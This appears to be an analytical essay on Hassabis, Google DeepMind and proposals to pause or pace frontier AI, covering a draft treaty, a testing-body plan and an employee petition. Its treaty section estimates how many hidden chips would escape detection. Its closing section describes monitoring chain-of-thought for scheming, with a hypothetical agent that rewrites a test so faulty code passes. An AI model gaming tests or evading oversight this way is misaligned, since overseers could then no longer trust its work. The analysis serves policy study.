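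Hassabis also did not say who would decide that everyone had stopped, or offer to bring a pause about. He told Chang that international cooperation is "going to have to change", but not who should change it. As a fallback, he pointed to his good terms with nearly all the other leaders of leading labs and to close work with Anthropic on safety and security protocols, but he did not offer to raise a pause with any of them. Six months later he published a concrete plan for a US-led testing body, whose rules, Axios reported, would apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin". The plan is good evidence that he was prepared to work for the minimum standards, but weaker evidence that he was prepared to work for a pause.

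### What checking a pause would take

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a fairly detailed answer to Hassabis's 2023 question about who would monitor a pause. It is the full version of the proposal by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The proposed halt could last decades, but a shorter pause would need many of the same checks.

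Under their draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would place these clusters in declared facilities, register their location, type and number, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them, although China's own chip industry is the main complication. The Taiwanese firm TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the shortage of which Hassabis had discussed with Albergotti.

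Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips are doing. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, and bans runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat below what DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. Cameras and power measurements would help inspectors check whether a site was doing what its operator had declared, and they could repeat some of the declared work to see if the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow connections make it hard to train new models but let customers keep using existing ones.

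For undeclared sites, the draft uses challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, but an executive council must first approve the inspection by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still gather evidence from satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and as a last resort the draft permits sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. But a government would want very good evidence before bombing a data centre, and it would normally get that evidence from an inspection.

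How much a cheat could do in secret depends mainly on how many chips it can hide. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table extends that figure to larger clusters, assuming that chips work equally efficiently in clusters of any size. It also includes Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find each cluster. The last column is for a run of 10^26 operations, which is closer in size to the leading companies' largest runs.

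| H100s in the cluster | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal without declaration | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

These figures are fairly encouraging for a pause on new frontier models. Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations within a year would take about 3,200 hidden chips, which intelligence agencies might or might not find. Finishing it within four months would take 10,000, which they would probably find. Secretly matching older models would be much easier than secretly surpassing the newest ones.

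Checks are much weaker for models that already exist. The draft limits further training of these to 10^23 operations, but 16 undeclared chips could pass that in about ten weeks. Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations, small enough to escape monitoring, would produce a model as capable as 10^24 operations do today. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside former AI companies. Perhaps 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies, which is few enough to track. But millions know the basics, and a small group trying a new approach on ordinary computers would leave very little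 for an inspector to find.

Existing models might do the forbidden research themselves. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough for this to matter much. By Davos, Amodei was saying that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code, and that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. If a lab's current models can invent better algorithms, stopping new training runs does not stop progress. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people use the models, which is harder and far more intrusive than checking for new training runs.

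A government that wanted to cheat would probably use its military data centres, where the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access. Hassabis worries about chips improving during a pause, but the draft bans research into more efficient AI chips and lets the council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. A pause of several years would therefore also restrict the chip industry, including Google's own chip designers.

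If every company and government had said yes to Chang's question that afternoon, a full count of the chips would have taken about four months under this plan. A cruder pause could have begun sooner. Governments could locate the largest data centres in days or weeks, and inspectors on site can confirm that a machine is off without working out what it was computing.

### Whether the answer costs anything

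Wright's objection that such support is easy to offer amounts to calling it "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for a nonbinding message that the sender loses nothing by sending. Suppose a pause would cost Google $20 billion and Hassabis thought there was a 1% chance of the whole world agreeing to one. The expected cost to Google of his answer would be $200 million if he meant to keep his word and nothing if he didn't. The answer immediately drew what Wright called an "online ovation" from AI safety advocates.

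Hassabis had little to lose by giving this answer, so it is poor evidence that he was sincere. Suppose a lab chief who would honour a pause has a 90% chance of answering as he did, and one who would not has an 80% chance, because the answer sounds good either way. Someone who began with even odds that Hassabis was sincere should then raise that probability only to 53%. The National University of Singapore published a related criticism of a later call for a pause, arguing that the people best placed to ask for one also have the most to gain from continuing.

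Hashim took the executives more at their word. In Transformer he described them as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma and "crying out for someone" to step in. He also pointed out that the timing was bad, because at the same meeting Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the world was "in the midst of a rupture" and that the institutions for solving problems collectively were under threat. If Carney was right, Hassabis's condition for supporting a pause, that everyone join, was becoming less likely to be met.

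PauseAI (2026), which campaigns for a pause, was more hopeful. Reporting on its march in London in February, it argued that a pause "is more likely than you might think", partly because Hassabis had supported one in principle, and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. His support could be useful even if Wright is right that the answer was easy to give. In an assurance game, even weak evidence can persuade a lab to pause if it is already nearly confident enough that its rivals will. With the same illustrative numbers, a rival who gave Google a 48% chance of honouring a pause would move to 51% after hearing Hassabis, just past the one-half threshold in the earlier example. Public support also makes it more embarrassing to refuse a real agreement if a government later offers one.

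The group Stop the AI Race, which had protested at Google DeepMind in September 2025 to ask Hassabis for this commitment, claimed some credit after Davos, writing that "public pressure works". The group's influence is hard to establish, since he had talked about a pause as early as 2022. On 21 March the group took the same demand to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, gave the condition for a pause as "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". By including "credibly", Trazzi at least acknowledges the problem of checking. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined a second march in July, praised the demand for its "elegance" in Sloan (2026), *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*.

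Michaël Trazzi, one of the group's organisers, thinks the promises would lead to an actual pause. "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause, I think we can enforce" it, he said, as quoted in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). But if every lab promises to stop only after the others have stopped, they can all keep their promises without anyone stopping. Someone has to set a date for them to stop together and confirm that they did. Hassabis's answer included neither a date nor a means of checking, and the organisers apparently did not think it settled the matter for Google. For the July march, Trazzi listed Google among the targets and added China to the condition.

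To show that Hassabis's answer was empty, a critic would need a case in which Google backed away from an agreement that was within reach, or refused an easy step toward one. Defenders would need to name a rival or a government that changed its position because of what he said. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, according to Fortune (2026), asked Washington for tools to slow AI down. Their request shows that a deal would have supporters inside the companies, but not that Hassabis's remarks at Davos persuaded them. Google could also supply evidence itself, for instance by letting outsiders count its chips. Amodei would have been the easiest person to win over, since he was sitting beside Hassabis and already wanted more time. But he didn't trust China to slow down, and Hassabis could not make promises on China's behalf.

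## The July 2026 plan for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, his most detailed plan for governing frontier AI. The essay proposes a US standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs, though Hassabis mentions this power in only part of one sentence.

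### Two races at once

Hassabis had previewed the argument at Stanford, in a conversation that the university's business school published in June. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked him whether the labs should still regulate themselves now that they were competing so hard. In the transcript by McDowell (2026), Hassabis replied that there were two races, one between companies, which was "pretty life or death for them", and another between countries, above all the United States and China. He said that nobody wanted a catastrophe and that the heads of the labs discussed safety with one another. But a lab that takes longer to make its model safe loses ground to one that simply releases its own. He called this a prisoners' dilemma and "the classic problem with the race to the bottom dynamic".

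If Hassabis meant the term strictly, a promise to slow down needs an enforcer. He did say that part of the answer was "some form of government involvement", but he worried that governments are too slow. He said that a rule written two years ago would already be "ancient history", and that leading scientists would not agree today even on a short list of the checks AI needs. He wanted light regulation that could change quickly and drew on what the leading labs were seeing.

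In the July essay he described "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress was outpacing understanding. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space", and he said they were not doing that. He told Axios that the cyber risks from current models were "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have those cyber abilities, as well as much more dangerous biological and nuclear ones.

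This is an argument for having more time. Most of the plan that follows it, however, is about testing.

### How the body would work

Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. It gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, which "essentially farms out oversight to Finra", according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them, which shuts them out of the business. So a regulator funded by industry can still have a lot of power, provided the law makes membership compulsory.

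The AI version would also get most of its money from industry, because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and highly paid staff. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would form the majority, and he had in mind winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that bear on national security.

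The standards body would first choose a set of benchmarks to decide which models to cover. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would count as a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds would be exempt, and Hassabis expects this exemption to cover startups and universities. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards, protect their networks, vet key staff and put enough money into safety research.

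At first, labs would share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would also check that developers follow practices such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable to humans. Hassabis writes that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", "formalisation could quickly follow". A frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

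The body would revise the tests often, "perhaps quarterly to start", and drop any that had become too easy. This deals fairly well with the problem he raised at Stanford, because lawmakers would only have to settle the procedure, and the experts could keep changing the tests. Labs would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

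Near the end of the plan, Hassabis writes that the framework could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Some press coverage made this sound stronger than it is. The headline of *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) gave the body "the power to hit pause". That power would let the body order a lab to stop, whereas coordinating a slowdown might involve only convening the labs.

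### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American lab finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and wants to release it on 1 May. The standards body exists, and sharing is still voluntary.

Hassabis does not say who would run the benchmarks that determine whether the model is frontier-class, or when. Suppose the model easily qualifies. From 1 March the lab's engineers use it to write code and help build its successor, and nothing in the plan covers this period. The lab might hand the model over on 1 April, but because the plan calls for "up to" 30 days, it could also wait until 28 April and leave the testers about three days.

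Suppose the testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks and sometimes hides what it is doing. While the scheme is voluntary, the lab can still release the model, at the risk of bad publicity and perhaps a government order. Under the later, compulsory scheme, the lab could not deploy the model in the United States until the model passed. The lab could apparently still sell it abroad and use it internally, so the test would not prevent a pre-release accident like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

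Even if every lab complied fully, routine testing would hardly slow the field. If a lab that releases models in January, May and September had to add 30 days of testing to each, it would release them in February, June and October. Each model would arrive a month later, but they would still be four months apart, because the lab would train the next model while it waited. A lasting slowdown would have to come from models failing the tests or from the slowdown clause.

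Hassabis writes "if deemed necessary" but doesn't say who would decide whether a slowdown is necessary. If three labs' models failed the deception tests in the same quarter and some board members thought everyone should slow down, the decision could fall to the board, the agency above it, the president or the labs themselves. A board with an independent majority would probably act sooner than the labs that pay for it, and an administration worried about China might never act.

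He also doesn't tie the decision to any particular evidence. Wall Street, from which he borrowed the model, has a written trigger for a coordinated slowdown. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Traders know the trigger and the length of the halt beforehand, so nobody has to argue for a halt during a crash. AI has no measure as clear as a share index, and a precise number may be too much to ask of a short essay. But a rough measure would have helped, such as the share of its developer's research that a model can do unaided.

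It is also unclear whether labs would have to obey a call to slow down. Once the test was compulsory, the body could in principle refuse to pass any model from a lab that ignored a slowdown, which would be a heavy penalty. But under Hassabis's plan, access to the market depends only on the test. Until the test became compulsory, the body would have to rely on persuasion, and even willing labs might hesitate, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking US antitrust law. Courts have sometimes protected the financial industry's joint rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. Federal oversight might therefore be as important for making a slowdown legal as for enforcing it.

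The phrase "slowdown in development" suggests that Hassabis means training and research as well as release. But the rest of the plan applies at release, when testers receive a finished model. To check on training, they would need some way to monitor data centres, such as the chip registers and on-site inspectors that researchers have proposed for an international treaty. Hassabis proposes nothing like that. A lab could agree to slow its development but carry on as before, and the body might not suspect it until the lab's next model turned out to be surprisingly good.

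The framework would be hardest to enforce on foreign labs. Hassabis writes that it "could apply" to frontier models from any country, open or closed, but its only leverage over a foreign lab is access to American customers. A Chinese company that earns its money at home can do without those customers. If it publishes its model's weights, Americans can download the model even though the company sells nothing in the United States. Three days after the essay, the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that by late August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, over the protests of Nvidia and other technology companies. Such a ban might keep untested models out of American products, but it would not slow training in China.

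### How it differs from a CERN for AGI

Hassabis still favoured his older idea of an international research centre. At Stanford he said that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, with the best minds criticising one another's work. He said AGI would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later", and that in the meantime society could have benefited from specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

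By that estimate, the CERN route includes a ten-year slowdown from the start, while in the July plan slowing down is an emergency measure. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) noted that Hassabis's proposal followed "Plan A", a blueprint by some influential researchers for delaying superintelligence through international coordination. Unlike the July plan, Plan A has delay as its whole purpose.

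The July plan needs only one government and a handful of companies to agree, and it requires much less of Google, which would keep its models and their revenue. But the labs would keep racing each other while the standards body inspected their models.

The plan is also in some tension with what Hassabis told Emily Chang at Davos in January, that a pause by the West alone would be no use. A slowdown coordinated from Washington would start with American labs. He might reply that he wants the US body to become "a strong starting point" for international standards, and that somebody has to go first. That seems right for testing, which is useful even if only one country does it. But he would have to explain why American labs should slow down first now, when he had thought it pointless six months earlier.

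### Support from rivals and interest from Washington

Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, all praised the plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Amodei and Altman had recently published their own proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a dangerous model. Altman wanted a US-led international forum, loosely based on the nuclear inspectorate, that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

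Martin Peers wrote in The Information that "those accolades won't get us far". Hassabis's rivals also had a commercial reason to praise the plan. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's best models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI then restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". A standing body with known tests would make releases more predictable, which a lab could want without wanting to slow down. The praise is good evidence that his rivals would accept testing, but not much evidence that they would accept the slowdown clause.

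Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published, and he called what he was hearing from the administration "very positive". Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Officials wanted to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and technology companies frustrated by improvised rules.

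Others in Trump's circle took the opposite view. David Sacks, the president's former AI czar and still an adviser, reacted to the Chinese model Kimi K3 by complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. That complaint becomes more persuasive as Chinese models look stronger, so any slowdown would be hardest to get when China and America are closest in AI.

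### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Axios reported the worry that rules meant to make AI safer would entrench the biggest labs, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through complicated certification. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute was never about whether AI needs guardrails but "over who writes them".

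Hassabis's plan partly answers this objection. It exempts small developers, puts open-source representatives on the board, and ends the labs' role in writing the tests once the body can write its own. The exemption is the best of these measures because it spares a startup the cost of certification while its models are well behind. It does less for a company that is about to catch up, which would have to start paying for compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

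In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy specialists compared labs paying their own examiners to issuers paying the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this kind of conflict by giving public members more seats than industry, but they warned that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. They proposed that only money from outside the industry fund decisions about what counts as "safe" and "tested", while the labs could pay for shared testing equipment. This is a sensible fix, and it keeps industry funding for computing power, the part of Hassabis's idea that depends on it most.

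They raised other problems that FINRA has never faced. A test showing how a model could help build a weapon would be a national security secret, unlike a broker's accounts, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. Allies might not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. There is also no settled science for testing these models, so passing a test might be weak evidence that a model is safe.

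In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A politically controlled body could delay one company's model for reasons unrelated to safety.

Capture would be most damaging to the slowdown clause. Labs have some interest in honest tests, because a disaster at one company would hurt them all. But a slowdown would immediately cost the body's funders money, so they would probably argue that it was not yet necessary. Gomez's worry also applies in reverse, since a lab with a comfortable lead might welcome everyone being held to the same pace.

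### What had become of the plan by December 2026

Hassabis told Axios in July that he was thinking in terms of "months" and ideally wanted the body operating "before year-end". The administration drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in late August that the order had stalled. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

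OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The working group had discussed well-known people for its leadership, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

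The CERN idea never got this far, and Google's part in it is evidence that the company took the July plan seriously, even after Hassabis had given up running DeepMind. But much of the plan was dropped along the way. According to 李, the new authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how labs should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself, since a centre at the Commerce Department already does some of that. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round.

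李 does not list coordinating a slowdown among the body's functions. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had not set out any enforcement powers either. Without a federal overseer, nobody can bar a failing model from the US market, and the antitrust risk of agreeing to slow down is greater.

There was no sign by early December that the standards body had launched. The US government had turned instead to a voluntary accord with six companies, including Google, and each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

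## Google DeepMind's senior researchers and the Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after Hassabis published his plan for a standards body, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the Pacing the Frontier statement, to help develop ways to slow AI down. Two Google DeepMind executives and many of its best-known safety researchers signed it. Neither Legg nor Hassabis, who was still chief executive that day, was on the launch list. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but Google apparently did not.

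### What the statement asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

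The signatories do not ask anyone to use these tools yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down later with support from a third party.

A person could sign the statement while doubting that a slowdown will ever be necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered this a strength because it let people with very different views of the danger support the same preparations. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom the post quotes, called the statement "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories meant AI replacing humanity. The blogger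 agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but thought the ambiguity was the right choice.

### The signatories at Google

On launch day, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories to the code-sharing site GitHub as *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

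The most senior Google DeepMind signatories were Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, the vice president in charge of AI safety and alignment. Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda, Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong and Tom Everitt, who all work on safety, also signed. So did Gregory Wayne, a distinguished scientist, and at least two people who listed their jobs as work on stages of model training. Sekhon is perhaps the most interesting signatory because he works on strategy rather than safety. Constantin notes that the following month he linked spending on AI to machines improving themselves, the process that the signatories want the world to be able to pace.

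Google employees left 16 of the 70 comments on the site. Several described a conflict between their work and their worries. Swante Scholz wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and he thought those dynamics made catastrophe much more likely. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Others wanted time for specific research. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team working on how people can oversee AI, thought the problem was solvable but needed more work. Xerxes Dotiwalla wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

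Dragan, Sekhon, Shah, Nanda and Krakovna left no comments there. Nanda posted elsewhere that coordinating a change of pace "will be hard and needs prep", so making sure the option exists was "obviously good".

Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, was the most sceptical of the company's commenters. He expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it "could do more harm than good if done without proper care". He signed because, if governments or labs do try it, he wants them to have a plan rather than improvise during a crisis. People who oppose slowing altogether are unlikely to have signed, and there may well be many of them at Google. Pichai is the most senior person there on record in favour of speed, having told staff eight days later that they had to accelerate.

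Hassabis, Legg and Kavukcuoglu are not among the 867 people named on the launch-day list. They could have signed later or anonymously, but a lab's chief executive seems to have little reason to support the statement in secret. Amodei signed under his own name, so running a lab did not rule out signing publicly. Still, Hassabis's absence is only weak evidence that he disagreed, because he had just proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown, and Stephanie Chan, a staff research scientist at Google, cited him in her comment as one of the leaders who supported being able to slow down.

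Google's silence as a company is more revealing. OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the means. Anthropic said it supported the petition. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists only these two companies as official endorsers. Google may have had legal reasons for staying out, since US judges had ruled in 2024 and 2025 that it held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology, and Chan listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination. But competitors can generally petition the government together without breaking those rules, and endorsing a request for research would have had little downside for Google.

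### How much the numbers show

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, counted the signatures again that evening and divided them by each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Endorsed by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Apparently not |

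The Google percentage is the least reliable of the three. The headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The share within DeepMind is therefore probably lower than 1.9%. Roughly one in a thousand of Alphabet's about 190,000 employees signed.

Even exact percentages of staff who signed would be weak evidence of what employees think. Suppose 40% of staff at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree with the statement. If a quarter of the supporters at Anthropic hear about it in time and are willing to sign, 10% of its staff will sign. If only one in 20 supporters at Google DeepMind do, 2% of its staff will. Those figures are close to the real percentages, even though opinion at the two companies is identical in this example.

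There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Anthropic employees could sign knowing that their chief executive had signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. Google employees had no such signal from their company's leaders, and some may have worried about their careers. The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, and early signatures on any petition depend partly on whom the organisers know. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so some people may have signed in alarm that week who would not have signed a month earlier.

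The totals also include people with opposing views. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam signed while hoping that any new tools for governing AI would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Who signed the statement is more informative than how many did. Google's management would certainly have noticed the signatures of its chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety, so it at least tolerated them. The statement may also help labs trust each other. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs see that all the others also think they need to slow down. That is right if the labs are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would still race, however many employees had signed.

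### What pacing automated AI research would involve

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the statement's claims in a report. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work of AI research. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. IFP found it harder to establish how much this automation speeds up AI progress overall, or how dangerous the result would be.

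It also called the term "pacing" vague and proposed a more precise version. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer.

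This might not slow AI down compared with today. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips for research, and AI agents triple the productivity of each of those chips. If the lab then crosses a threshold and moves half of them to serving customers, the remaining 30% do as much research as 90% would have done before. If progress depends only on how much research the chips do, the lab advances one and a half times as fast as it used to, instead of three times. IFP accepts this, writing that "paced" research might still improve AI much faster than happens now.

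A Google leader who supports pacing in this sense could therefore support a rate of progress that many people would find alarming. Hassabis said at Davos that he would like a slightly slower pace than the field was predicting, but that could also be alarmingly fast, since the field was predicting very fast progress.

Google might lose fairly little money by accepting IFP's version. It rents out computing power through its cloud business and runs AI in products with billions of users, so it could still earn money from chips it took off research. A lab with fewer customers would lose more. But Google would have to let somebody check that it had moved the chips, which would be difficult because AI agents doing research and AI agents working for customers can run on the same chips and use the same finished model.

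IFP wants the US government to start on this problem now. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. The center would lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, and one project would be a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. IFP chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research proved harmless, which largely addresses Sawyer's concern about acting without preparation.

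But its 23 recommendations for policymakers are in tension on China. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, and it also wants talks with China about managing rapid AI progress. A larger lead would give American labs more time to slow down safely, but China might be less willing to open its data centres to inspectors from a country that was trying to hold it back.

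Setting the thresholds may be harder than building the data centre. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing how to verify pacing commitments before there is a settled way to measure the risk. Companies publish results from tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, a threshold based on what models can do would be workable sooner than one based on whether they are safe.

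### Legg and the DeepMind Institute

On 16 September, seven weeks after the statement, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform. Legg, who is also its managing editor, directs it with Hassabis and Manyika. In their launch essay, the three directors write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". The institute, which describes its essays as "conversation starters", opened with the launch essay, pieces on economic policy, utopian thinking and the readability of AI reasoning, and a reprint of Hassabis's July plan. None of the summaries on its home page mentions slowing down.

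Legg did discuss slowing that week, in an interview with the Financial Times. According to Constantin, he said AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. He described Amodei's new proposal to slow frontier releases as "interesting directionally" and "worth considering".

Legg's wording is cautious and commits him to less than Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos. But Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question about a worldwide pause, while Legg was responding to a rival lab head's actual proposal, which Google could have taken up that month.

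Legg's remark about safety controls would be a stronger commitment than Hassabis's if Legg meant it literally. Hassabis usually makes slowing depend on what other labs and countries do, whereas Legg's principle depends only on a lab's own safety work. A lab that found its models had outrun its controls would have to slow down even if all its rivals carried on. Legg may not have intended to go that far in an interview, and he does not run Gemini's development. He also gave no test for when capabilities have outrun controls.

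### Shah and Dragan on readable reasoning

Reading what models write while they work is one way to find out whether controls are keeping up. Shah and Dragan argue in their essay for the institute, "The case for reasoning transparency", that people can monitor this writing for scheming and deception. They call it a window into an AI's reasoning that "we must strive to keep" open.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why the window exists. A model can only get so far in a single step of computation, so to solve a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues from there. These notes are its chain of thought. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a faulty program, and the agent writes that it would be easier to change the test so that the program appears to work. A person or another AI reading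 the notes could stop the agent before it changed the test.

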